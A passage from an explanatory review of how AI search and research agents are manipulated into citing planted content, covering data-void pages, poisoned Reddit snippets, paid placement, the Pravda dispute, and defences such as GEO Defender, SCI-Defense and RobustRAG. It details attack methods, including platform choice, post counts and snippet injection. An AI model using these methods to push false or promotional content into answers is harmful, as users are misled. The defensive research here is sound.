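Across all three topics and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker. The articles on programmers competed with existing writing on the subject. The keyboard was as new as the protocol, but a system asked about keyboards can recommend real ones instead. With only one topic of each kind, the experiment can't separate these explanations from other differences between the topics.

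An answer can also cite a page without repeating its claims. Perplexity cited the articles about the protocol in 37% of its answers without repeating any markers, while Doubao repeated markers in 66% of its answers.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park. They published one post per topic on each of Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, the three platforms that had worked best, and collected 2,100 answers over seven days. Of these, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one answer. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the systems misread its name. The most successful topic, a photography project, appeared in answers from eight systems.

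Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the most topics. DeepSeek cited none of the ten or of the original three. In the survey of 120 questions, its citations were the least concentrated of any system's, so posting on a few popular platforms may be a poor way to reach it, though the study did not test this.

To separate the effect of the platform from that of the text, the team wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations. One article in each pair went on a platform that AI systems often cited, and the other on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first in all five cases. The team then added more posts on the less-cited platforms. The best of these platforms needed 20 posts before any AI system cited one. A self-hosted WordPress site received no citations within a week, even with 40 posts.

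Extra posts on a preferred platform brought more citations in total but fewer per post. One article on Sohu about an invented device earned 24 citations across the ten systems, while 20 articles about another device earned 128, an average of 6.4 each. Each article count was tested with a different device, so the devices themselves may explain some of the difference.

These results suggest that AI systems give a new post some of the credit its platform has earned, even though the platform's popularity is poor evidence of whether someone with a new account can be trusted. AI systems may also keep citing a false post for some time after it is removed. The team deleted its articles on the eleventh day of the main experiment, and Doubao was still citing the ones about the protocol four days later.

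### Data voids

A data void is a query for which little or no reliable content exists. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described in 2019 how people exploit these gaps in ordinary search engines. A page normally needs links or a good reputation to outrank its competitors, but in a data void it has hardly any competitors. For example, if a seller invents a supplement called Ulvexa and a parent asks an AI system whether it is safe for children, the seller may have written every page the system can find.

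Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 data voids and published one page to fill each. The team, from New York University Abu Dhabi, used five methods:

- attaching a false claim to a recent event;
- coining a new term;
- giving an outdated term a new meaning;
- renaming a familiar idea;
- inventing a conspiracy that leads people to ask loaded questions.

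One page, for instance, explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. Another presented "heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit over emotional harm, as protections for pregnant women.

The team waited 25 days and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer cited the page, used its content without a link or listed it as a source. Of the 504 answers, 31% met this definition, nearly always by citing the page.

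The sites had three levels of visibility. High-visibility pages were on a site more than six years old that other sites already linked to. Medium-visibility pages were on new sites that the team submitted to Google by hand. Low-visibility pages were on similar new sites that the team left for search engines to discover.

| System | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
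| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

The overall success rate of 31% depends partly on how many pages the team assigned to each visibility level, and it rises to 42.3% without the low-visibility pages. The main difference between medium and low visibility was submission to Google, which suggests the low-visibility pages failed because the systems' searches never found them. The same problem might explain why the Fudan team's WordPress site got no citations. An established site helped a great deal with Gemini but not with ChatGPT. Since that site differed from the new ones in age, links and hosting, the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

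False claims about recent events were the most successful, and those about conspiracies were the least. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines may favour recent pages and that loaded questions may make AI systems more cautious, but did not test either explanation.

The way the pages were written made no detectable difference. In a preliminary study, the team had found that ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve and cite pages with technical terms, statistics and references. They then put these features, along with an early summary and safety advice, into 46 of the 56 pages. The comparison with the other ten, which lacked them, was large enough to rule out a doubling or halving of the odds of success, but not a smaller effect. Wording may matter less in a data void because the system has few other pages to choose from.

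Users couldn't reliably protect themselves by choosing another system or sounding sceptical. A sceptical tone lowered the odds that the manipulation would succeed by about 23% and an excited one raised them by about 30%, but both differences could be due to chance. Using more of the false page's words in the question raised the manipulation's success rate on ChatGPT from 29% to 39%. Someone spreading a rumour could therefore benefit from teaching people which words to search for.

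Only 40 (26.8%) of the 149 answers that cited or used a page's content included a warning. The share was 16% for neutral questions and 41% for sceptical ones. About 22% of all 504 answers passed on false content without a warning.

The method works only if people ask about the topic the planted content covers. The study assumed that a rumour had already led the user to that topic, so the page about Ulvexa might not appear if the parent asked which supplements are safe for children. The study also used only harmless claims, and AI systems may be more careful with dangerous medical advice.

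### Adding a comment to a page that many questions retrieve

Most commercially valuable questions, such as which antivirus program to buy, already have many pages competing to answer them. Instead of publishing another, an attacker can add a comment to a page that AI systems already retrieve. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report.

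A single page can still matter when an AI system runs many searches. Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps and restaurants in Austin, to three open research systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the systems retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same pages kept coming up. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

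To find a page that AI search agents retrieve often, an attacker can search for a range of questions on a topic and note which results recur. If the agents retrieve a discussion thread for 60% of the questions, one comment there could affect up to 60% of their reports. The share of reports that mention the attacker's product will be smaller, because an agent does not use everything it retrieves.

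To avoid publishing anything false, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. For each topic, they took the user-written page that came up most often and added about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract a search engine shows with each result. The added words recommended a product or business that did not exist.

| System | Text reached the agent | Report mentioned the product, if reached | Report mentioned the product, overall |
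|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

A real attacker would probably be less successful, because the test assumed that the search engine would always include the new comment in its snippet and that no moderator would remove it. The agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, and newer models may be harder to fool.

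In a second test, the researchers used whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, adding about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. The added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented product still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. Placing the text at the end probably weakened the attack, since some systems cut off long pages.

The results also varied by product. In the snippet test, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports whose agents had seen the added text, depending on the system. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to accept claims about unfamiliar cryptocurrencies.

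The researchers could not test commercial agents without planting false content on the live web, but they compared the sources these agents cited. User-written sites supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's system therefore seems much less exposed to false content planted on such sites, although it may have read user-written pages without citing them.

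### Who supplies the sources for political answers

Political questions also have many competing sources, including the parties themselves. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now outdated, with 20 questions about each of 14 parties in the United States and Japan. They asked each model every question five times in September 2025, which produced 4,200 answers.

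They then sorted the cited sites by how hard it would be for an attacker to publish there. Barriers were low for social platforms and personal sites, medium for news organisations and companies, and high for governments and universities. The parties' own websites formed a separate group.

Japanese parties supplied 61% to 63% of the citations in answers about themselves. American parties supplied 44% with GPT-5 and under 30% with the other two models. Gemini cited low-barrier sites more than the other models did, at 30.9% of its citations for American parties and 19.9% for Japanese ones.

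The choice of system mattered most for some small parties. On questions about the Libertarian Party or the Constitution Party, GPT-5 took more than 90% of its citations from the party's own site, while the other models took around 40% from low-barrier sites. Small parties get less coverage, so an outsider's page has less competition, but a system that relies on the party's own site avoids much of the risk of citing such a page.

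These percentages probably overstate the influence of low-barrier sites. Mochizuki and colleagues also compared the wording of answers with that of the cited pages, and low-barrier pages tended to match less closely. The study shows where an attacker could place content, but not that anyone had done so or that planted content would have changed the answers.

### Self-made rankings and the market for placement

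In 2026 a BBC reporter published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs on his own website, and put himself first. ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated it. Nobody else had ranked journalists this way, so he had created a data void and filled it with one page. The Fudan team's WordPress posts, by contrast, failed. Search engines may have found a working journalist's site more easily, but a single demonstration can't establish the reason for the difference.

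Companies can use the same method with real products by publishing "best of" lists that rank their own products first. If somebody asks for the best payroll software for dental practices, a payroll company's own list may be the closest match, because few independent reviewers will have compared products for such a narrow group. If the AI system repeats the ranking without mentioning who wrote it, the user won't know the main reason to doubt it. Such a list isn't necessarily dishonest, since the company may believe its product is the best and may say that it wrote the list. Google would have to judge the company's purpose to penalise the list under its spam rules.

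After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already trying to plant recommendations there, and changed how they moderated posts. The researchers then simulated such an attack using 460 questions about supplements and drugs with little evidence behind them. The false text reached the agent in 21.5% of cases, and 10% of all reports recommended a compound that did not exist. The rate was lower than in the main tests, probably because the questions were more varied and no single page came up for most of them.

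Some companies sell placement as a service. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised GEO or closely related marketing, eight of them in China. Their cheapest plans cost from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China and from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market. Most offered to track AI answers and write content, and a few offered to post it on other sites. The companies claimed between 5 and 800 clients, but the researchers did not check these numbers or whether the services worked.

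The team bought one service, posing as researchers who wanted more attention for an invented imaging technique. They chose the seller's cheapest option, which cost $14. Within 28 minutes of payment, the seller had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, for about $1.08 each. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated some of its made-up details. The seller's accounts had previously posted about various unrelated businesses, which gave them a history that new accounts would lack. The 13 posts might also look like independent agreement, although they all came from one order.

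A single purchase can't show how often the service works, since a service that succeeds only one time in five could still succeed on the first try. The topic was also a data void, so the purchase reveals little about what $14 would achieve for a hotel or a bank with hundreds of competitors. The seller may have contributed labour and accounts but no special skill, because Doubao had cited the team's own posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol within a day. The only citation the team reported came from Doubao, and they checked it within an hour or so of publication, so how long it lasted is unknown.

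### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has asked chatbots about false claims the network spreads and counted how often the chatbots repeat them. NewsGuard argues that the network floods the web so that AI systems will absorb and repeat its message. Critics and supporters of this idea often call the practice "LLM grooming".

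Maxim Alyukov and co-authors disputed the flooding explanation in a 2025 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. According to Guerra and colleagues, Alyukov's team found links to Kremlin-aligned sites in the answers of several popular chatbots but attributed them to data voids rather than flooding. On this view, chatbots cite these sites when they find little reliable material on a question, and the number of articles the network publishes matters much less.

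The two designs measure different things. An audit built around the network's own false claims can show how chatbots handle those claims, but not how often ordinary users encounter them. It may also exaggerate the effect of flooding, because reliable outlets are likely never to have discussed an obscure false claim, so the audit would consist largely of data voids. The study by Alyukov and co-authors was also observational. If the network publishes most heavily on subjects that other outlets ignore, scarce reliable coverage and heavy flooding will occur together, and researchers cannot single out either as the cause.

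The controlled experiments partly support both sides. Guerra and colleagues got false claims into answers using one page per claim, so flooding isn't necessary when a data void exists. But the Fudan team's 20 articles on one invented device received more than five times as many citations as its single article on another, so volume may help even within a void. Flooding could also work because a network that publishes on thousands of subjects is more likely to have a page ready when a new void opens, for instance in the hours after an explosion, before reporters have established what happened.

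A better test would start with questions chosen without looking at what the network has published. For each one, researchers would record how many reliable pages and how many Pravda pages a search returns, then ask several AI systems the question repeatedly. If flooding matters by itself, citations to the network should rise as it publishes more pages, even on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. If data voids are the main cause, citations to the network should be rare on those subjects, however much it publishes. Citations to the network on a neglected claim should also fall when a reliable outlet first covers it, even though the Pravda pages remain online.

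Researchers would also need to ask the same questions with web search switched off. A model that still repeats the network's claims probably learned them in training, while one that repeats them only with search switched on is getting them from pages it retrieves. Neither result would show whether the network's owners meant to influence AI systems, human readers or search engines, since the same articles could serve all three purposes.

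## Defences inside AI search

The operator of an AI search system can rank manipulated pages lower after retrieving them, limit their effect on the answer, or penalise the sites that publish them. All three defences are harder to apply to pages manipulated only by rewording, because good pages often also contain the wording that attracts citations.

### Demoting rewritten pages

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) present GEO Defender, which targets pages that a GEO method has rewritten. They argue that fact-checkers miss these pages because the original facts are unchanged, and that filters for odd text miss them because they read fluently. A filter for statistics, citations and an authoritative tone would catch them, but would also remove many of the best pages.

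GEO Defender first corrects the reranker. It uses 36 training cases, made by taking 12 questions with ten web pages each and rewriting one page per question with each of three GEO methods. The training teaches the reranker to rank the original page above its rewritten version. The reranker also learns to rank another relevant page above the rewritten one, so that it doesn't just memorise the differences between particular pairs.

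The team froze the reranker, a small open model, and trained an add-on that adjusts its scores. They turn the scores for all the candidate pages into probabilities and define the correction to page d as

r(d) = log(P_new(d) / P_old(d))

A positive correction promotes the page and a negative one demotes it. For each pair, the training minimises

−log σ(β[r(preferred page) − r(rewritten page)])

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. This loss falls as the gap between the two corrections widens. A further penalty, (r(original) − r(other page))², discourages the add-on from favouring one honest page over another.

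Suppose the frozen reranker gives the rewritten page 3 points, the original 2 and the other honest page 1.5. If the add-on subtracts 2 points from the rewritten page, that page falls to last place and the honest pages keep their order. Adding 2 points to the original would also put it above the rewritten page, but the other honest page would still rank below the rewritten one, and the change would incur a penalty of 4.

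Some rewritten pages still reach the language model, so GEO Defender also gives the model written rules. Each rule covers warning signs, evidence that a page is sound despite them, and whether the model should use the page, keep it as a fallback or ignore it. Another language model wrote the rules by comparing good training answers with those that had cited the rewritten page or left out too many legitimate pages. The model that answers users needs no retraining, so the method works even with models that a company can use but not modify.

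The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 88 new questions. For each question, they rewrote one of the ten candidate pages with seven GEO methods, four of which had not been used in training. The reranker passed five pages to the model, and an attack counted as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page. The last column of the table gives the number of citations to the other pages as a percentage of all citations in answers to the same questions when no page had been rewritten.

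| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Citations to honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Filter for odd text | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| General warning to the model | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

With GPT-5.5, the corrected reranker cut the success rate from 45.45% to 10.06%, the rules cut it to 10.39%, and the two together cut it to 5.03%. Citations to honest pages fell to 77.99% with the rules alone, compared with 98.79% with the reranker alone. The rules transferred well between models, and those written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro protected Claude Opus 4.8 slightly better than its own rules did.

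### What the training treats as an attack

Li and colleagues define an attack as the malicious use of a GEO method and accept that manipulation differs from optimisation in intent. But their training labels record only whether a program rewrote the page, so a clinic that rewrites a clumsy page to answer its patients' questions could look like an attacker. They also count every original page as honest, although these pages came from the live web and their owners may already have optimised them or filled them with falsehoods.

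The measure of success is also too broad, because it includes citations that the original page would have earned anyway. The ordinary reranker put the rewritten page in its top five in 345 of 616 tests, or 56%, compared with the 50% expected for a page picked at random from ten. Much of the 50.32% success rate may therefore come from citations the page would have earned anyway. If so, cutting the rate to 6.20% removes the unfair advantage but also nearly excludes the page, along with any facts that no other page contains.

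The premise that rewritten pages stay factually faithful is also doubtful. One of the seven methods, by Aggarwal and colleagues, put unsupported numbers into product descriptions when Kong and colleagues used it. A fact-checker could find such numbers.

The researchers also tested every defence against the same rewritten pages. A program like CORE, which revises a text until it ranks well, might learn to avoid what the corrected reranker penalises.

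### Looking for sales talk

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, look for persuasion instead of signs of rewriting. Their system has a language model score each text from 0 to 1 on five devices:

- appeals to authority;
- social proof, such as claims that everyone is buying the product;
- urgency;
- attacks on competitors;
- a step-by-step story that ends in a recommendation.

The strongest device usually decides the result. If it scores m, and m is at least 0.65, the text's total is at least

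0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65)

The system moves a text to the bottom of the ranking if its total reaches 0.55. A text in which one device scores 0.7 and there is little else totals 0.53 and keeps its place. If that device scores 0.8 instead, the total is 0.59 and the text drops. The system can then show the seller which device caused the demotion, so the seller can appeal.

In tests on 1,152 attacks that CORE produced, SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the invented reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. In a smaller comparison, cutting every product description to 500 characters blocked just as many attacks but pushed 4.5% of honest products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

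Even with a false-positive rate of 1.2%, the system can demote more honest listings than it catches manipulated ones. If 100 of 10,000 listings were manipulated, it would catch about 93 of them and demote about 119 honest ones.

The system also did much worse on web pages, where the attacks sounded less like sales pitches. It caught 98% of the arguments and all the invented reviews on Amazon listings, but only 50% of the arguments and 77% of the invented reviews on web pages. It also missed most of the simpler rewriting methods when the team applied them to product listings.

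| Change to the listing | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Invented quotations | 69.8% |
| Added references | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| More confident tone | 2.1% |
| Keyword stuffing | 1.9% |

SCI-Defense doesn't judge whether claims are true, so an invented measurement passes as easily as a real one. These simpler changes barely improved a product's rank in the team's tests, but they may still help a page get cited.

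GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. Three of the four authors also helped develop CORE. Yu and colleagues report that TopCited.ai, which the paper lists as an affiliation, already uses the system.

Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotion can penalise small publishers who are simply describing their own products, while a lax one favours whoever can produce the most content. He recommends measuring how a defence affects competition and the variety of sources, as well as how many attacks it stops.

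### Comparing pages with one another

Other defences look for pages that don't fit with the rest. A planted page often repeats the user's question so that the search will find it, which can make it resemble the question more than it resembles the honest pages. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, use this to rerank ten retrieved pages and keep five. They connect each pair of pages with a weight of

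max(S − α(Q₁ + Q₂), 0)

where S is the similarity between the two pages, Q₁ and Q₂ are their similarities to the question, and α sets the penalty for resembling the question. A calculation like PageRank then favours well-connected pages.

Suppose α is 0.3. Two honest pages have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.5 each to the question, so their connection has a weight of 0.6 − 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.3. A planted page has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.4 to one of the honest pages. The weight of their connection would be 0.4 − 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.5), which is below zero, so the two pages get no connection.

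On one set of questions, the best version of GRADA reduced the success rate of planted false answers from 55.7% to 3% with GPT-3.5, but the researchers planted only one page per question. Several planted pages may resemble one another and form a well-connected group, so GRADA needs most of the retrieved pages to be honest. It is also unlikely to demote a GEO-rewritten page, which probably still resembles other pages on its subject. It might be more likely to demote a reporter's exclusive story, because no other page contains the same information.

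*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to handle several planted pages at once. It sorts the retrieved pages into two clusters by meaning and removes a cluster whose pages are suspiciously alike. The language model then writes down relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining pages and discards what conflicts.

The comparison provides most of the protection when there is only one planted page. In one test with Mistral Nemo, an older model, a planted false answer succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 54% after clustering alone and 13% after both steps. But the comparison helps only if the model knows something about the subject. A model can reject a page that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, but it can't reject claims about the Cactus Gravity Protocol because it knows nothing about it. It might also reject a correct page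 about something that changed after its training.

A system can also estimate reliability by checking pages against one another. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes *ReliabilityRAG* as a system that looks for contradictions and keeps a set of pages that don't contradict each other. If it keeps the largest such set, and four honest pages say a supplement is unsafe for children while three planted pages say it is safe, it will keep the honest pages. But if the supplement's seller plants two more, it will keep the five planted pages instead. A planted page that praises a product no other page mentions contradicts nothing, so it can stay in either case.

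The same paper's own method, TrustPropRAG, uses feedback to spread trust between related documents, much as TrustRank spreads trust along links. If the feedback came from users, an attacker could supply some of it through fake accounts.

### Answering from each page separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved text. The system, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one bad passage can spoil only one of those answers. It doesn't try to identify bad pages.

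Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the highest mountain, each retrieved passage gets one vote, and all ten passages support Everest. If an attacker replaces one passage, Everest wins nine to one. If he replaces four, he still loses six to four, but five gives him a tie. In general, he can't change the result if the winner's lead among the remaining honest passages is greater than the number he controls. This holds whatever he writes, even if he knows exactly how the defence works.

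The margin is usually smaller in practice. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer. If only three of the ten passages name Everest and the attacker replaces passages that give no answer, two planted passages lose three to two, and a third makes it a tie.

Simple voting doesn't work for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps the common ones. With the researchers' settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of ten usable answers, so an attacker needs only two planted passages to get a false keyword such as "Fuji" onto the list. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

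The researchers tested RobustRAG on questions about recent news, with ten passages from Google Search. With the Mistral 7B model and one bad passage, it could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions. In two simulated attacks, it answered 72% correctly, while an undefended system answered 5% and 16% correctly. Without an attack, RobustRAG got 71% right and the undefended system 69%, so the defence did not reduce accuracy in this test. When five of the ten passages were bad, RobustRAG could not guarantee any correct answers.

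In speed tests, RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system. Answering from one passage at a time also works better for simple questions than for those that require facts from several pages. Using larger groups of passages improves accuracy, but one bad passage then spoils its group's answer.

Xiang and colleagues expect bad passages to be rare because an attacker is unlikely to get past a search engine many times for the same question. That is reasonable for a question like which mountain is highest, but in a data void the attacker may have written every page. The guarantee also assumes that the question has a correct answer. If someone asks for the best payroll software, honest reviewers may each prefer a different product, and two planted pages that agree could make theirs the one named most often.

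### Google's rules for AI answers

On 15 May 2026 Google widened its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The definition already covered attempts to deceive users or manipulate Search into ranking content highly. Schwartz compares the old and new wording in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

Google enforces the rule as it does its other spam policies, with automated systems and occasional human review. Many of the techniques it lists are older than AI answers, such as cloaking (showing search engines a different page from the one visitors see) and publishing many near-identical pages for similar searches. Both leave evidence that Google can check. Rewriting a page in a style that makes a model more likely to cite it may leave none, because the result can look just like the clear writing Google recommends.

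Penalising whole sites also works badly against planted comments, because demoting Reddit would hurt millions of users who had nothing to do with the comments. Reddit's moderators are better placed to remove them.

In the European Economic Area, Google may now rank a page like the casino promoter's separately from the rest of the medical site instead of penalising it. The casino then no longer benefits from the medical site's reputation. Outside the area, Google can still penalise the page.

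The new definition doesn't show how often Google penalises sites for manipulating AI answers, or whether those answers have improved. To measure its effect, researchers would need to ask the same questions repeatedly over several months. In ordinary search, Bevendorff and colleagues found that pages full of affiliate links regained ground between updates, so a check soon after a crackdown could overstate the improvement. The rule also applies only to Google Search, so a site that Google demotes may still appear in AI answers from a company that uses another search engine.

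Google can also remove individual answers. In January 2026, it removed some AI summaries after *The Guardian* found inaccurate health information in answers to searches about the liver, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. This may be quick once somebody reports a problem, but it leaves unnoticed errors in place.

### Warnings, disclosure and audits

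An AI system can also warn users when it has little evidence for an answer. Methods like RobustRAG already count how many passages answer the question and how many agree, so the system could tell users when only two of ten contain an answer. Honest pages about a rare disease would trigger the same warning, but users could still read them. The system would have to count independent owners instead of pages, because one owner can publish many pages.

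*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues for governing the whole answer. It warns that a few sources may gain influence that others find hard to contest, and that answers can contain undisclosed commercial influence. It calls for better ways to contest answers, accurate disclosure, outside audits, and measurements of how long optimised content stays visible.

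When a payroll company ranks its own product first, an AI answer that cites the ranking could disclose in one sentence that it comes from a company that sells one of the products. A system could often detect this by comparing the site's name with the product's maker. Detection would be much harder if the company had secretly paid a blogger to publish the list. Martinez recommends checking for conflicts of interest and recording which source supported each part of an answer, which would help an investigator trace a payment that came to light later.

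The company running the system can measure a page's influence by generating answers with and without it. If the system recommends a product in 60 of 100 answers with the page and 25 of 100 without it, the page raised the recommendation rate by 35 percentage points. Outside auditors can't remove a page from the search results, so they have to ask many questions and compare the answers over time. Google forbids automated queries without its permission. This makes it harder for spammers to test their pages, but the rule also applies to independent auditors who want to run large tests of Google's answers.

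## What every defence has to assume

In a hypothetical case, thirty websites rate six vacuum cleaners, A to F. Ten sites give high marks to A and B, ten to C and D, and ten to E and F, and each group gives the other machines low marks. Only the first group tested anything. The dishonest owner of the second group copied the first group's marks and moved each one two machines along, so that A's marks went to C, C's to E and E's to A. The owner of the third group moved them four along. All three groups are therefore equally consistent, and the copies even reproduce the small differences between testers.

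A rule can't find the honest group if it uses only the marks and treats all sites alike and all machines alike. Suppose it chose A and B. If the machines are then renamed, with A and B becoming C and D, C and D becoming E and F, and so on, the rule must choose C and D, because it treats all machines alike. But the renaming only turns each group's marks into another group's, so the data still contain the same thirty sets of marks. A rule that ignores who gave which marks must therefore still choose A and B, which is a contradiction. The rule can list all three answers, give no answer, or pick one at random and be right a third of the time.

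The argument resembles the symmetry theorem for Sybil identities, but here every site could have a different owner. A language model might break the tie because it learned in training that A is a good machine, but that information would not come from the marks. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes the same attack on a system that collects ratings, and concludes that when fewer than half the raters are honest, only the system's own ratings can break the symmetry.

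### A short list of answers

A system can be useful even if it lists several possible answers instead of choosing one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a system can learn when most of its data may be hostile. It assumes that a fraction α of the data points are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and it assumes nothing about the rest, which an attacker may choose after seeing the honest ones. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate to within a stated error, but it doesn't identify which.

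Suppose each site publishes measurements of a machine's noise, suction and battery life, and honest measurements scatter around the true values. False measurements close to the honest ones can't shift the average much, while those far away form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can treat as a separate answer. To make a false cluster as convincing as the honest one, the attacker needs about as many sites in it. If a third of the sites are honest, the data can hold at most three clusters of that size.

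In general, the list needs about 1/α answers. When the goal is to estimate an average, one of them lies within a constant multiple of

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the truth, where σ limits how widely the honest measurements scatter in any direction. Leaving out the constant, this is about 2.3σ when a third of the data are honest and 5.5σ when a tenth are. If at least 51% are honest, the algorithm needs to return only one answer.

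Charikar and his co-authors then add a small verified sample, and call this semi-verified learning. They expect about log(m) verified points to be enough to choose among m answers. For example, if each check rules out half of the remaining answers, three checks can pick one of eight and ten can pick one of about a thousand. If the checks are noisy, more of them are needed.

A designer without verified points can partly replace them by guessing which points are honest. Suppose 10% of the data are honest and a method needs two verified points. About one random pair in 100 contains only honest points, so if the designer runs the method on 300 random pairs, there is a 95% chance that at least one pair is entirely honest. But this produces 300 answers, and the designer still needs outside information to choose one.

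A longer list can also contain a more accurate answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved this for honest data that follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. To get within ε standard deviations of the truth, the list needs roughly

exp(log²(1/α)/ε²)

answers, however many features each data point has. If a third of the data are honest and the unknown constants are 1, this means 125 answers for an error of 0.5 and about 240 million for an error of 0.25.

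The number of verified points grows more slowly, from about 19 to about 310 under the same assumptions. With 1,000 features and no untrusted data, the designer would need about 4,000 verified points for an error of 0.5. Untrusted data can therefore save a lot of checking. But the amount of untrusted data the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the algorithm is still far from practical.

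### What the verified sample must be like

The verified points must be correct and must also come from the same distribution as the honest data. If the designer verifies only famous vacuum cleaners, because reliable tests of them are easy to find, a dishonest group can copy the true results for those machines, lie about the obscure ones and pass every check.

Steinhardt and his co-authors avoid this by having a manager rate randomly chosen items after the raters have submitted their ratings. Their algorithm looks for large groups of raters who agree, and the manager's ratings show which group to believe. The manager's workload doesn't grow with the number of raters or items. It is roughly proportional to

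1/(βε²)

where β is the share of items the manager wants to select and ε is the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selecting the best 10% with a loss of at most 0.1 would take about 1,000 ratings, before a constant and a logarithmic factor. The corresponding figure for each rater is 1/(βα³ε⁴), or 2.7 million ratings if a third of the raters are honest. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this figure is probably higher than necessary.

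The guarantee covers only average quality, so a group could still lie about a single product. If a group lies about 10% of machines, five random checks will find none of the lies 59% of the time, and 22 checks will find none about 10% of the time. If the group lies about one machine in 10,000, even 1,000 checks will miss the lie about 90% of the time. That lie would hardly change the average, but it could be worth a lot to the company that makes the machine.

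The theorem also requires honest raters to make independent errors and to rank items roughly as the manager would. The manager's opinion is therefore the standard of truth, and raters who know better than the manager count as unreliable. For an AI search system, the manager might be the company's own staff, hired fact-checkers or a testing laboratory. Someone has to choose and pay these people, and the theorem assumes that they are honest.

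If random checks are meant to frighten individual raters into honesty, the number needed grows in proportion to the crowd, as *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2016) showed. Suppose a rater saves $1 by guessing and loses $20 if a check catches the guess. The manager must then check at least 5% of raters, which means 50 out of 1,000 or 50,000 out of a million. The paper's hierarchical schemes avoid this growth. Steinhardt's method also avoids it, because each of the manager's ratings tests a whole group of raters at once.

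### Which features make a source accurate

A verified sample helps a designer choose among sources as they are now, but sources change once a rule rewards them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before]

where Y is the outcome the designer cares about, such as the accuracy of a page, and E stands for the average. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, they say that it encourages gaming.

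Suppose half of all pages cite sources and get 80% of their facts right, while the other half cite nothing and get 50% right. The average is 65%. An AI search company starts to favour pages with citations, and every page adds them. Two explanations of the original gap lead to different results:

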